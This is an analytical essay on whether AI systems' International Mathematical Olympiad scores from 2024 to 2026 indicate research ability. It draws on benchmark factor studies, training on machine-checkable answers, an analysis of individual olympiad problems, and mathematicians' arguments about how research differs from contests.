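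Epoch AI warns that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025 and will therefore correlate with almost any other test, because newer models tend to score higher on both. Two studies from 2026 tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. Krakauer had complete scores on five benchmarks for only 19 models. One component explained 90 per cent of the variation in those scores before the adjustment and 77 per cent after it.

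Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The same model can appear more than once, at different reasoning settings. The leading factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation the benchmarks shared, and 59.6 per cent after adjustment for release date. These figures exclude variation specific to a single benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with Krakauer's or Epoch AI's.

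Much of the agreement therefore remains after the adjustment. Zhu also notes that the trend over time includes real progress, because later models have better data and training. Removing the trend is better suited to judging which of this year's models is best than to predicting what next year's models will be able to do.

The general factor may also be weakening as training changes. Krakauer found that, on a set of four benchmarks, one component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, but if the new training improved some abilities much more than others, it would probably cause one.

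The four benchmarks in Zhu's study that imitate paid work or tasks with many steps are the most relevant to research. They did not form a separate factor, so models that did well on exam-like tests generally did well on these too. However, several factors predicted a model's score on one of them slightly better than a single general factor did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. Using several factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark had a variance of 1.

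None of these studies measured whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem and make progress on it for months. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark accuracy and claims to have solved open problems are different kinds of achievement and should not be treated as levels on one scale. A strong general factor among test scores makes it more plausible that research ability rises with that factor, but establishing the correlation requires other evidence.

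### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI distinguishes two reasons why one factor might dominate. In what it calls the "deep" case, a single ability underlies success on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves results on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

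A weaker pattern in the data slightly favours the contingent explanation. The next component after the general one separated models that were good at multi-step computer tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at the computer-task end, hence "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents without investing similarly in mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant.

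If the contingent explanation is right, contest scores depend heavily on what developers train for. Since late 2024, much of that training has used problems whose answers a machine can check.

### Training on answers that a machine can check

Reinforcement learning on such problems typically works like this:

1. The developer collects problems that come with a quick check. It may be a known numerical answer, a set of hidden test cases for a program, or a theorem stated in Lean.
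2. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A verifier gives each solution a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce solutions like the ones with above-average rewards and less likely to produce the others.
5. The process repeats over many thousands of problems.

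In one common version, each solution's weight in the model's update is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. Nobody has to write out a good solution, but a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad.

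Contest problems suit this kind of training very well. Decades of past papers are available with answers, checking an answer takes seconds, and solutions are short enough for the model to make many attempts. The training also rewards nearly the same skill that the contest measures. A research project may take a year, and other people may recognise the value of its result only later, so it provides few rewards, and they arrive slowly. Contest scores would therefore probably rise first, even if the training eventually improved research skill too.

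Olympiad proofs are an intermediate case. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that reasoning models had been good at tasks that are easy to verify, but that written proofs are not trivial to evaluate. For the 2025 olympiad, her team worked partly on ways to grade outputs that are not single answers. Another solution is to have the model write its proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof does, and base the reward on whether the proof checker accepts them. This also works for open problems, because Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before. But Jiang and colleagues emphasise that a proof can pass the checker without its result being new.

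### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." If contest scores become a target, they may come to reflect preparation for the contest rather than general ability.

Suppose a model's contest score is the sum of its general reasoning ability and its contest technique, and that only reasoning helps with research. As long as developers don't train for the contest, models differ mainly in reasoning, so the score is a good guide to research ability. Then a developer trains for the contest and raises its model's score by 20 points, 18 from technique and 2 from reasoning. Anyone who attributes the whole gain to reasoning will overestimate the improvement in research ability tenfold.

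This can happen without cheating or contamination, because a model can learn what olympiad problems are like without having seen the new ones. Davis and Marcus (2025) reported in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Google DeepMind gave its 2025 system a collection of good solutions and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Human contestants prepare in much the same way. Agarwal and Gaule considered whether contestants from poorer countries had trained harder and so had less mathematical ability than contestants from richer countries with the same score, though they noted that training facilities were presumably better in richer countries.

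The law undermines contest scores less when the split between technique and reasoning favors reasoning. In the example the split was 18 to 2, but if it were 5 to 15, a score obtained by targeted training would still be quite informative about research skill.

### Whether the training carries over

OpenAI's researchers expected much of the gain to be general. Alexander Wei told Scientific American that the team chose general-purpose methods, hoping they would also work outside mathematics. He measured progress by how long a problem takes a skilled person, from a few seconds for primary-school homework to about ten minutes for a question in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 90 minutes for an olympiad problem. A model that can work coherently for longer should be more useful in any subject. A model's ability to recognize when it cannot answer a question is not specific to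 mathematics either. Wei gave the example of problem 6 at the 2025 olympiad, where the model offered no answer instead of making one up.

Davis and Marcus argued that there was little reason to assume the techniques would work on other kinds of problem, because neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had explained why its system was so much better than earlier ones. They also dismissed a prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year as "pure fantasy". That dismissal looks much too confident now that AI has proved famous open theorems. However, those proofs do not settle whether the techniques carry over to other problems, because developers could have trained the later models on research mathematics as well.

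Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "general". A training method is general if developers can use it in many subjects, perhaps with new problems and a new way of grading for each. An ability is general if a model that learns it in one subject can use it in another without further training. OpenAI's account supports the claim that the training method is general, but inferring research capability from a contest medal requires the ability to be general.

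The most direct test would be to train one copy of a model only on contest problems and another copy on the same amount of unrelated material. Both would then attempt research tasks that neither had trained for. If the contest-trained copy did much better, its contest skill would have carried over to research. If it improved only on contests, it would have learned mostly contest technique.

Outsiders can run weaker tests. They can compare models released within a few months of each other, which largely removes the effect of time, and see whether those that do better in contests also do better at research. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But nobody outside the companies knows what a model was trained on, so it is hard to be sure that a task is unusual for it.

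Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training tasks for particular industries, which would be mostly unnecessary if ability carried over completely from one field to another. Ability may still carry over in part, with the extra training making up the difference. The less it carries over, the more the arrival of AI research capability depends on when developers build training for research itself, which is hard to infer from a contest medal.

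## What the olympiad scores of 2024 to 2026 measured

The best AI score at the IMO was 28 points in 2024 (silver-medal level), 35 in 2025 (gold) and the maximum of 42 in 2026. But the three exams were not equally hard, and the systems worked under different conditions.

The most detailed guide to difficulty is *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025), by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. It rates problems in steps of 5. A 5 is the easiest problem fit for the IMO. Members of the top teams may begin to struggle at 25. No country should expect full marks at 40, and a 50 is "brutal", with perhaps fewer than five solvers. Chen stresses that the ratings are his opinion. They also count tedious detail as difficulty, so a long routine calculation can get a high rating even if a machine would find it easy.

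### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind used two specialised systems in 2024. AlphaProof, which includes a language model, wrote its proofs in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 wrote its proofs in a language Google had devised for Euclidean geometry. Students had nine hours to solve the problems as they appeared on the exam paper. For the two systems, experts translated the problems into formal languages and the proofs back, and the computation took two to three days, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

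The systems solved four problems, which Chen rated 5, 10, 25 and 40. Their 28 points were one short of gold.

The problem rated 40 was problem 6, about functions that satisfy a given condition. People solve it by proving one general property of such functions after another. AlphaProof applied the condition over and over until it had a long case-by-case proof. As Epoch AI pointed out, the organisers' guide for markers had seven solutions and none looked like AlphaProof's. Epoch AI doubted that this way of working would help with most interesting mathematics. (Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, so this solution did not bear on his 4 per cent forecast.)

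The two problems AlphaProof missed, rated 35 and 45, were both in combinatorics. One was to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with a hidden monster in almost every row. The answer is three, however large the grid. Finding it takes little background knowledge, but the solver has little to calculate before seeing how to get around a monster.

### Gold in 2025 and who marked it

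A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Both solved the first five problems but not the sixth, and scored 35 points each, the gold cutoff.

IMO coordinators, who grade the students, marked Google's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The choice of markers could have mattered because neither company had a point to spare for gold. In *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Google DeepMind's Thang Luong said that anyone who had skipped the official process might have lost one point and got silver.

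Official marking covered only the answers. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge in their announcement that the IMO did not validate Google's system, process or model. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the organisers also could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* is also sceptical about the marking. It describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Students' scripts go through a much more formal process. There were no formal rules for AI participation, so a company could presumably have withheld a bad result, whereas the IMO publishes every student's scores, including zeros.

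But both companies published their proofs, so anyone can check them. One reader in the same discussion went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get full marks. The remaining doubts are mainly about how the systems produced the proofs.

### The six problems of 2025

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) went through the paper problem by problem, using Chen's ratings.

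| Problem | MOHS rating | Subject | What it asks of a person | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | One insight | Replaced the insight with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Long, dull work | Did the work |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | The obvious steps | Took the same steps |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Patient checking of cases | Took the same approach |
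| 5 | 15 | Algebra | The obvious steps | Took the same steps |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Original ideas and a long proof | Did not find the answer |

Problem 3 shows what "obvious" means here. It concerns functions f that turn positive integers into positive integers, with the condition that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest c for which f(n) can never exceed c times n. Since the condition holds for every a and b, the natural thing is to try convenient values:

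1. Let a and b both equal n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)ᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾. It clearly divides the second term, so it must divide nⁿ as well. If p is prime, f(p) is therefore 1 or a power of p.
2. Let a be an odd prime p. If f(p) is not 1, then b and f(b) leave the same remainder on division by p, whatever b is. A little more work shows that f(n) = n for every n, and then c = 1 is enough. For every other function, f(p) = 1 for all odd primes.
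3. For those other functions, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n. Taking a = n and b = r makes r a divisor of rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
4. Let b = 3. Because f(3) = 1, f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. When n is 4 this is 80, and the largest power of 2 dividing 80 is 16, or four times n. The same reasoning gives a limit of 4n for every n.
5. The limit is reached if f is 1 at odd numbers, 16 at 4 and 2 at all other even numbers. The answer is therefore 4.

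The models' proofs followed this path with small variations. Chen, who marked problem 3, writes in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that he started on the problem at five in the morning and had written a full solution by six. He normally feels lucky to solve a closing problem within four and a half hours, so he knew then that the medal cutoffs would be high.

Problem 1 was the easiest for people but gave the models more trouble. It concerns n lines that together pass through every point of a triangular grid with n points on each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants must find how many of the lines can be sunny. nor-blog's *IMO 2025* (2025) begins with the observation that the number of points grows with the square of n, while the number of lines grows only with n.

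The key step is to count the points on the edge of the triangle. When n is 4, there are nine, and a line that does not run along a side can pass through at most two of them. Four such lines cover at most eight points, so one of the lines must run along a side. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces any larger case to n = 3, which is small enough to check by hand.

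Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while the AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributed this to poor spatial intuition. Readers of the coordinator's account judged the proofs more favourably. One found OpenAI's very human and Google's less intuitive but neater. Epoch AI's view that the proofs showed no new ability depends to some extent on such judgements, which are partly a matter of taste.

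Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 by 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The answer is 2,112, though a natural first guess is 4,048. Of the 630 contestants, 569 scored zero and six solved it, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

The 2025 IMO had no problem with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale. Among the papers from 2000 to 2024, only the 2001 paper has no problem rated from 30 to 45. In May 2025, Google's Deep Think model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 IMO could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because it had no problem of that difficulty.

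The result was evidence of reliability. Each model submitted one answer per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. A model with a 70 per cent chance of solving each problem would get all five right only 17 per cent of the time, and it would need about an 87 per cent chance on each to do so half the time. Epoch AI considered this the real achievement, since no program can automatically check proofs written in ordinary language.

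Epoch AI later tried to fill part of the gap. *Math competitions* reports a test of the public version of Deep Think on two problems from 2024, the snail problem (rated 35) and problem 6 (rated 40), which AlphaProof had solved. The model failed both in all ten attempts. The public version was weaker than the one that reached gold, so the test suggests a limit somewhere above 25 but doesn't establish the stronger model's limit.

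### What Epoch AI had expected

Before the contest, Epoch AI wrote down how it would interpret each outcome. It gave AlphaProof a 70 per cent chance of gold if Google released a result, but warned that this might reveal nothing new, because the system could work laboriously through five suitable problems. A silver or gold for a language model would show that these models were getting better at proofs, and solving problem 3 or 6 would be at least a leap forward in proof-writing. Epoch AI mainly expected the best language model to solve three problems. It gave only a 5 per cent chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution to any problem.

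Two language models then solved problem 3, and in August Epoch AI called the result incremental, although the forecast had given it only a 5 per cent chance. That forecast depended on the difficulty of the paper as well as on the models' ability. From 2000 to 2024, Chen rated either closing problem at 25 or below in only three years (2001, 2015 and 2016), so much of the surprise was that a closing problem was this easy. Epoch AI had also said beforehand that it would need to read the solutions before judging them.

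Still, "we didn't learn much" is a slight overstatement. Public language models had been solving two of the six problems on a comparable exam, and proofs were a known weakness. Five complete proofs at the first attempt were well beyond Epoch AI's main forecast and were good evidence of the improvement in proof-writing that, according to the preview, a gold would show.

### How the format changes a score

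Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, raised a separate problem, which is that scores depend on the conditions of the test. He imagined changing the rules for a human team. The students might get several days per problem, use algebra software, work together, or take hints about which approach to try. Their leader could rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Under such rules, he argued, students who would not always win bronze in the normal competition might reliably reach gold.

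Several of these changes resemble what AI developers did. The 2024 systems had days to compute and received translated problems. Google's 2025 model kept to the time limit, but it explored many solutions in parallel and had a collection of worked solutions and general advice on IMO problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likens generating several answers and choosing the best one to having students work separately and agree on which solution to hand in.

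The way a model is run and prompted can greatly affect its score. *MathArena* (2025), which tests public models on new competitions, found that they all scored below 40 per cent on the 2025 olympiad paper, too low for bronze. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. For each answer, MathArena had already let the model write 32 solutions and choose one by judging them in a knockout tournament. A UCLA professor then reported a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a more elaborate harness and no further training. The prompts included hints, such as using induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2.

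The results are still not trivial, because most school students would score close to zero even with all the advantages Tao described. The format matters most when comparing two AI systems, or an AI system with a medallist, because a few points can decide which ranks higher.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a score of 42. The news agency AFP reported that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the testing rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. This process was more orderly than the one in 2025, but the time limit alone isn't enough to work out how much computation a system used.

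Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in a family of three. Other laboratories' systems matched its flawless score in unofficial tests. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the Olympiad paper to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four.

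The students' results are the best guide to the difficulty of the 2026 IMO, because Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) does not include MOHS difficulty ratings. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the median mark was 7 on problems 1 and 4, 2 on problem 5, 1 on problem 2, and 0 on problems 3 and 6.

Strong teams also struggled with problems 3 and 6. In the winning Chinese team, four of the six members solved problem 3 and five solved problem 6, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. Britain tied for eighth, with only one member solving problem 3 and only one solving problem 6, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). By Chen's definitions, these results point to ratings well above 25. Problem 3 may be easier than its results suggest, because the difficult problem 2 could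 have used up the students' time.

The perfect scores therefore covered some of the range that the 2025 paper had skipped. Problem 3 is an example, because the obvious approach fails. Two players divide a stick. The first marks up to n points, then the second does the same, and they cut the stick at every mark. They then take turns choosing pieces, starting with the first player. Contestants must find how much of the stick the first player can be sure of getting.

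With one mark each, the answer is two thirds. The first player marks the stick a third of the way along. If the second player halves the longer piece, there are three equal pieces and the first player gets two of them. With more marks, the best division is into lengths that double each time, such as 1 : 2 : 4.

The harder part is to prove that no other division does better. The proof considers all groups of the first player's pieces. There are so many groups that two of them must have nearly the same total length, and the second player can make cuts that almost cancel one against the other. Chen gives a division that defeats every version of the strategy many people would try, in which the second player repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and cuts the longer one, either in half or to match the other.

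At least nine students solved each of problems 3 and 6 in 2026, while six solved the tiling problem of 2025, so the perfect scores do not show that the systems could have solved the tiling problem. The maximum score is 42, so the IMO can no longer separate systems that reach it.

### One ability, many medals

Past papers show just how fickle medals can be. Imagine a contestant who always solves problems that Chen rated 25 or below, never solves a harder one and never gets partial credit. With Chen's ratings and the cutoffs in the IMO's *Results*, this contestant's record would look like this:

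| Year | Problems solved | Score | Gold / silver / bronze cutoff | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 21 | 26 / 19 / 14 | Silver |
| 2016 | 4 | 28 | 29 / 22 / 16 | Silver |
| 2017 | 2 | 14 | 25 / 19 / 16 | None |
| 2018 | 3 | 21 | 31 / 25 / 16 | Bronze |
| 2019 | 4 | 28 | 31 / 24 / 17 | Silver |
| 2020 | 4 | 28 | 31 / 24 / 15 | Silver |
| 2021 | 3 | 21 | 24 / 19 / 12 | Silver |
| 2022 | 4 | 28 | 34 / 29 / 23 | Bronze |
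| 2023 | 3 | 21 | 32 / 25 / 18 | Bronze |
| 2024 | 3 | 21 | 29 / 22 / 16 | Bronze |
| 2025 | 5 | 35 | 35 / 28 / 19 | Gold |

The contestant's ability never changes, yet the result ranges from no medal to gold. A forecaster who saw only the last two rows would think the contestant had improved greatly in a year.

Partial credit can have a similar effect. In 2026 the gold cutoff fell to 29, and one model in Cline's test scored 30 with only three complete solutions (its marks were 7, 2, 3, 7, 7 and 4). The same total would have earned silver in 2025.

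Pooling several contests gives a larger sample than the six problems in a single contest, but it still yields few very hard problems. Epoch AI combined three competitions from 2025 with two problems from 2024 and had only three problems at its highest difficulty level.

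## How research problems differ from contest problems

Even a perfect olympiad score doesn't show whether an AI system can make progress on an unsolved problem. Several mathematicians made this point within weeks of the first AI gold in July 2025. By the end of 2026, some of their reasons had become much weaker, but others still held.

### What mathematicians argued in 2025

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote that when he arrived in Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University, who quoted him in an August article for Scientific American, missed selection for the United States olympiad team but still became a mathematics professor.

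Riehl's main point was that research problems can take far longer than contest problems. Selection for her country's team involved a nine-hour exam, whereas a problem at the frontier of mathematics can take nine years. She had also discussed mathematics with chatbots and found them mostly right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier.

In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto pointed out that Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed possible obstacles to AI doing research: handling long contexts, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

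Put together, their argument has three premises:

1. Research problems differ from contest problems, above all in how long they take.
2. Because of these differences, research needs abilities that a contest hardly tests.
3. Nothing else that outsiders knew about the 2025 systems showed that they had those abilities.

The medal therefore did not show that AI could do research. Concluding that research by AI was far off would also require assuming that the missing abilities would take a long time to develop, which none of the three mathematicians said in these remarks. Riehl wrote that AI was not there yet but gave no date, and Litt allowed that developers might soon remove some or all of the obstacles, or might already have done so. Davis and Marcus did make a prediction, calling the idea of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year a fantasy.

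Litt wrote that the olympiad result obviously did not put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, "clearly on the horizon". The proof came sixteen months later. His remark was a reasonable judgement of what five solved olympiad problems justified believing in July 2025, but anyone who took it as a hint about timing was badly misled.

Buzzard's example applies less well to machines than to people. An 18-year-old medallist knows very little of the mathematics that researchers use, and learning it takes years. A language model has already trained on much of the published literature, so its gaps may differ from the medallist's.

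### No guarantee of a solution

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the fullest list of differences. Shurui Liu, of Stanford's mathematics department, builds AI systems that prove theorems, and wrote the list in November 2026, after AI had settled several famous problems. Liu thinks contests are fairly similar to chess, since they have a fixed syllabus, a solution to every problem and a large archive to train on. Research differs in at least five ways. The first, which Liu calls open scope, is that nobody can promise that a solution exists or that known methods will reach it.

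The tiling problem from the 2025 olympiad asks for the smallest possible number of tiles. Contestants know that this number exists, that someone has proved what it is and that school mathematics is enough to find it. Mathematicians working on the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed, had no such assurance and did not know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. An AI-assisted counterexample disproved the conjecture for three or more dimensions in July 2026, but the two-dimensional case, which interests experts most, remains open. Some questions, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics.

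Since the results of 2026, much of this difference has depended on how many problems one has the resources to attempt. A mathematician can spend years on only a few problems that may lead nowhere, while a company can try thousands at once and report the ones it solves. According to Liu, the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in October came from about 4,000 attempted problems. It is therefore much easier to predict that AI will solve some open problems than that it will solve a particular one.

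### Techniques that do not carry over

The same techniques work on many contest problems. In problem 3 of the 2025 olympiad, for example, the solver makes progress by substituting convenient values into a condition on a function, which students practise on many similar problems. In research, a technique that solved one problem often fails on the next, which may need a new idea.

The unit distance problem, a good example of a research problem, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, AI disproved Erdős's conjecture about this problem using algebraic number theory, a subject far from plane geometry. Liu reports that many mathematicians considered the method novel enough for a top journal.

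That result considerably weakened the distinction, because a system that could only repeat the usual techniques for a type of problem would not have found it. But the proof applied existing theory in an unexpected place, and it is easier to imagine a well-read model doing that than inventing a new theory.

### Long proofs and accumulated errors

An olympiad solution usually fits on a few pages, while research proofs can run to hundreds of pages or far more. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) describes a proof of the stability of black holes, his own field, that fills well over 2,000 pages across many papers.

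Long proofs are harder to get right because one wrong lemma, or intermediate result, can invalidate everything that depends on it. Suppose a model gets each lemma right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. A proof with five lemmas will then be entirely correct 95 per cent of the time, but a proof with 200 lemmas will be entirely correct only 13 per cent of the time. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors and the model repairs them, the figure for 200 lemmas rises to 82 per cent.

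Liu's system Rethlas applies this idea. One AI agent writes a proof as a series of lemmas. A second agent, which has not seen how the first arrived at them, checks for errors and gaps, and the first revises the proof until the second finds nothing wrong. In a larger system, Danus, agents work like a research group and share a collection of checked facts. Pharos is a version for stronger models.

| Problem | Model without the harness | With Liu's harness | Time with the harness |
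|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy in algebraic groups | Wrong proof | Correct proof | 44 minutes |
| Polynomials of matroids | Incomplete | Counterexample | 4 hours 59 minutes |
| Tangent classes of matroids | No solution | Solved | About 5 days |
| New proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | No solution, even with expert guidance | New proof | 20 hours |

These are selected successes from Liu's own systems, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the harness's design from that of the extra computation it uses. Still, running a system for five days costs money but no longer requires an ability that AI lacks altogether. Of the differences between contests and research, length is the one that most clearly became a question of cost in 2026, and the one that Riehl and Litt had stressed most.

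### Knowing whether a step is progress

Olympiad markers have a scheme for awarding points to incomplete solutions, but researchers have nothing like it. Liu describes the rewards in research as sparse, because it is hard to tell whether a partial result matters or whether a long proof is completely correct.

Klainerman gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, an equation that gradually smooths out a curved space, hoping to reduce such spaces to standard forms. Grigori Perelman made the method work about twenty years later. Until then, nobody could have used a marking scheme to decide how many points Hamilton's idea deserved.

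Formal proof has removed part of this difficulty. In 2025 Riehl wanted AI proofs that a proof assistant such as Lean could verify, but thought the technology was not quite ready. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a Lean formalisation, reportedly of about 17 million lines. With enough computation, a developer can now check even a very long finished proof.

Proofs in ordinary language are still risky. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system Liu helped build, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints after the company's own model had missed them. A proof checker also doesn't help researchers decide whether an unfinished approach is worth another month, so that difference from contest problems remains.

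### What the written record leaves out

Developers can train a model for olympiads on decades of problems with solutions that experts have checked. The research literature contains errors and omits most of the failed attempts and intuitions behind finished proofs. The newest mathematics is not in a model's training data.

Riehl gave an example from her specialty, the theory of infinite-dimensional categories. Categories are structures for describing how mathematical objects relate. Every model she asked assumed that certain facts about ordinary categories also hold for infinite-dimensional ones, which experts know is false. A model trained on a lot of text about ordinary categories and little about infinite-dimensional ones can easily make this mistake.

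The literature is still messy, but it has proved less of an obstacle than Litt's list suggested. Developers have found ways to supply some of what is missing while the system works. Rethlas searches 8.51 million mathematical statements from papers and textbooks, but only in every other round, so that the model also has to think without looking anything up. It keeps notes on its failed attempts, but these cover only one problem and do not replace the experience a specialist gains from working on many.

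### After the proof

All five differences concern solving a problem and checking the solution. These are two of Liu's six stages of research, and the only two that Liu's own systems attempt.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, looks more closely at what should happen to an open problem. The essay, based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, assumes that AI will become reasonably good at research tasks and asks what mathematicians would then want from it. Tao starts with the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds a stage whenever the goal proves inadequate:

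1. Generate a proof. With no further requirement, many of the proofs will be wrong.
2. Verify it. A correct proof may still be one that nobody understands.
3. Communicate it clearly. Other mathematicians may still not use it in their work.
4. Have the community digest and accept it.
5. Incorporate it into the standard theory of the field, in its natural generality and with the right proof, which is often not the first one.

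Tao considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the least suited to optimisation by AI. Klainerman's comparison of Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois shows why this stage might matter more than the original proof. Abel proved that there is no general formula, like the quadratic formula, for equations of degree five or higher. Galois explained which equations can be solved by such formulas by studying the symmetries of their roots. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory transformed algebra.

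Tao argues that in the past, progress on one goal of mathematics usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often developed a new technique, other researchers formed a community around it, and students learned it from textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a usable proxy for progress on the other goals. Tao invokes Goodhart's law to argue that if AI developers optimise for one goal, progress on it can stop bringing progress on the others. He thinks this is especially likely because generative AI is good at producing work that only looks satisfactory, and because the industry gains from achievements that are easy to quote.

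AI could produce proofs faster than mathematicians can check or explain them. Suppose mathematicians produce ten proofs a month and can referee twelve. If AI raises production to 100, the backlog grows by 88 proofs a month. Automatic checking could clear it, but someone would still have to explain the proofs. Tao says that dozens of AI-generated proofs had already accumulated on sites such as the Erdős problems database, and that many had no expert willing to vouch for them.

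The most prominent results fared better. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the unit distance disproof, and other researchers analysed the structure of the Hadamard matrices (special grids of 1s and −1s) that AI had helped to find in August. These cases show that AI proofs can become part of human mathematics, but experts had strong reasons to work on famous results and are unlikely to give hundreds of lesser ones the same attention.

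Opinions differ on whether AI will learn to do the later stages too. Klainerman reports that Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 Fields medallists, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible. He argues that proving theorems does not show that a machine can invent concepts, and asks what objective a developer could have given a machine to make it discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

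His first point is sound and has the same form as the 2025 argument, that success at one task is limited evidence about another. His second point is weaker as a guide to the future, because Litt also listed unclear rewards as an obstacle to research, and AI went on to prove major theorems despite them.

### Testing research judgement

Choosing what to work on is harder to test than proving theorems, because there is usually no answer to compare with. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the old approach to reasoning tests obsolete. That approach used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours. Epoch AI recommended giving up at least one of these features, or the requirement that human experts do better than AI.

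*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses a task that is harder to grade. It tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

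The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60 per cent of pairs. Every other model scored close enough to 50 per cent that guessing could explain its score. Other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77 per cent.

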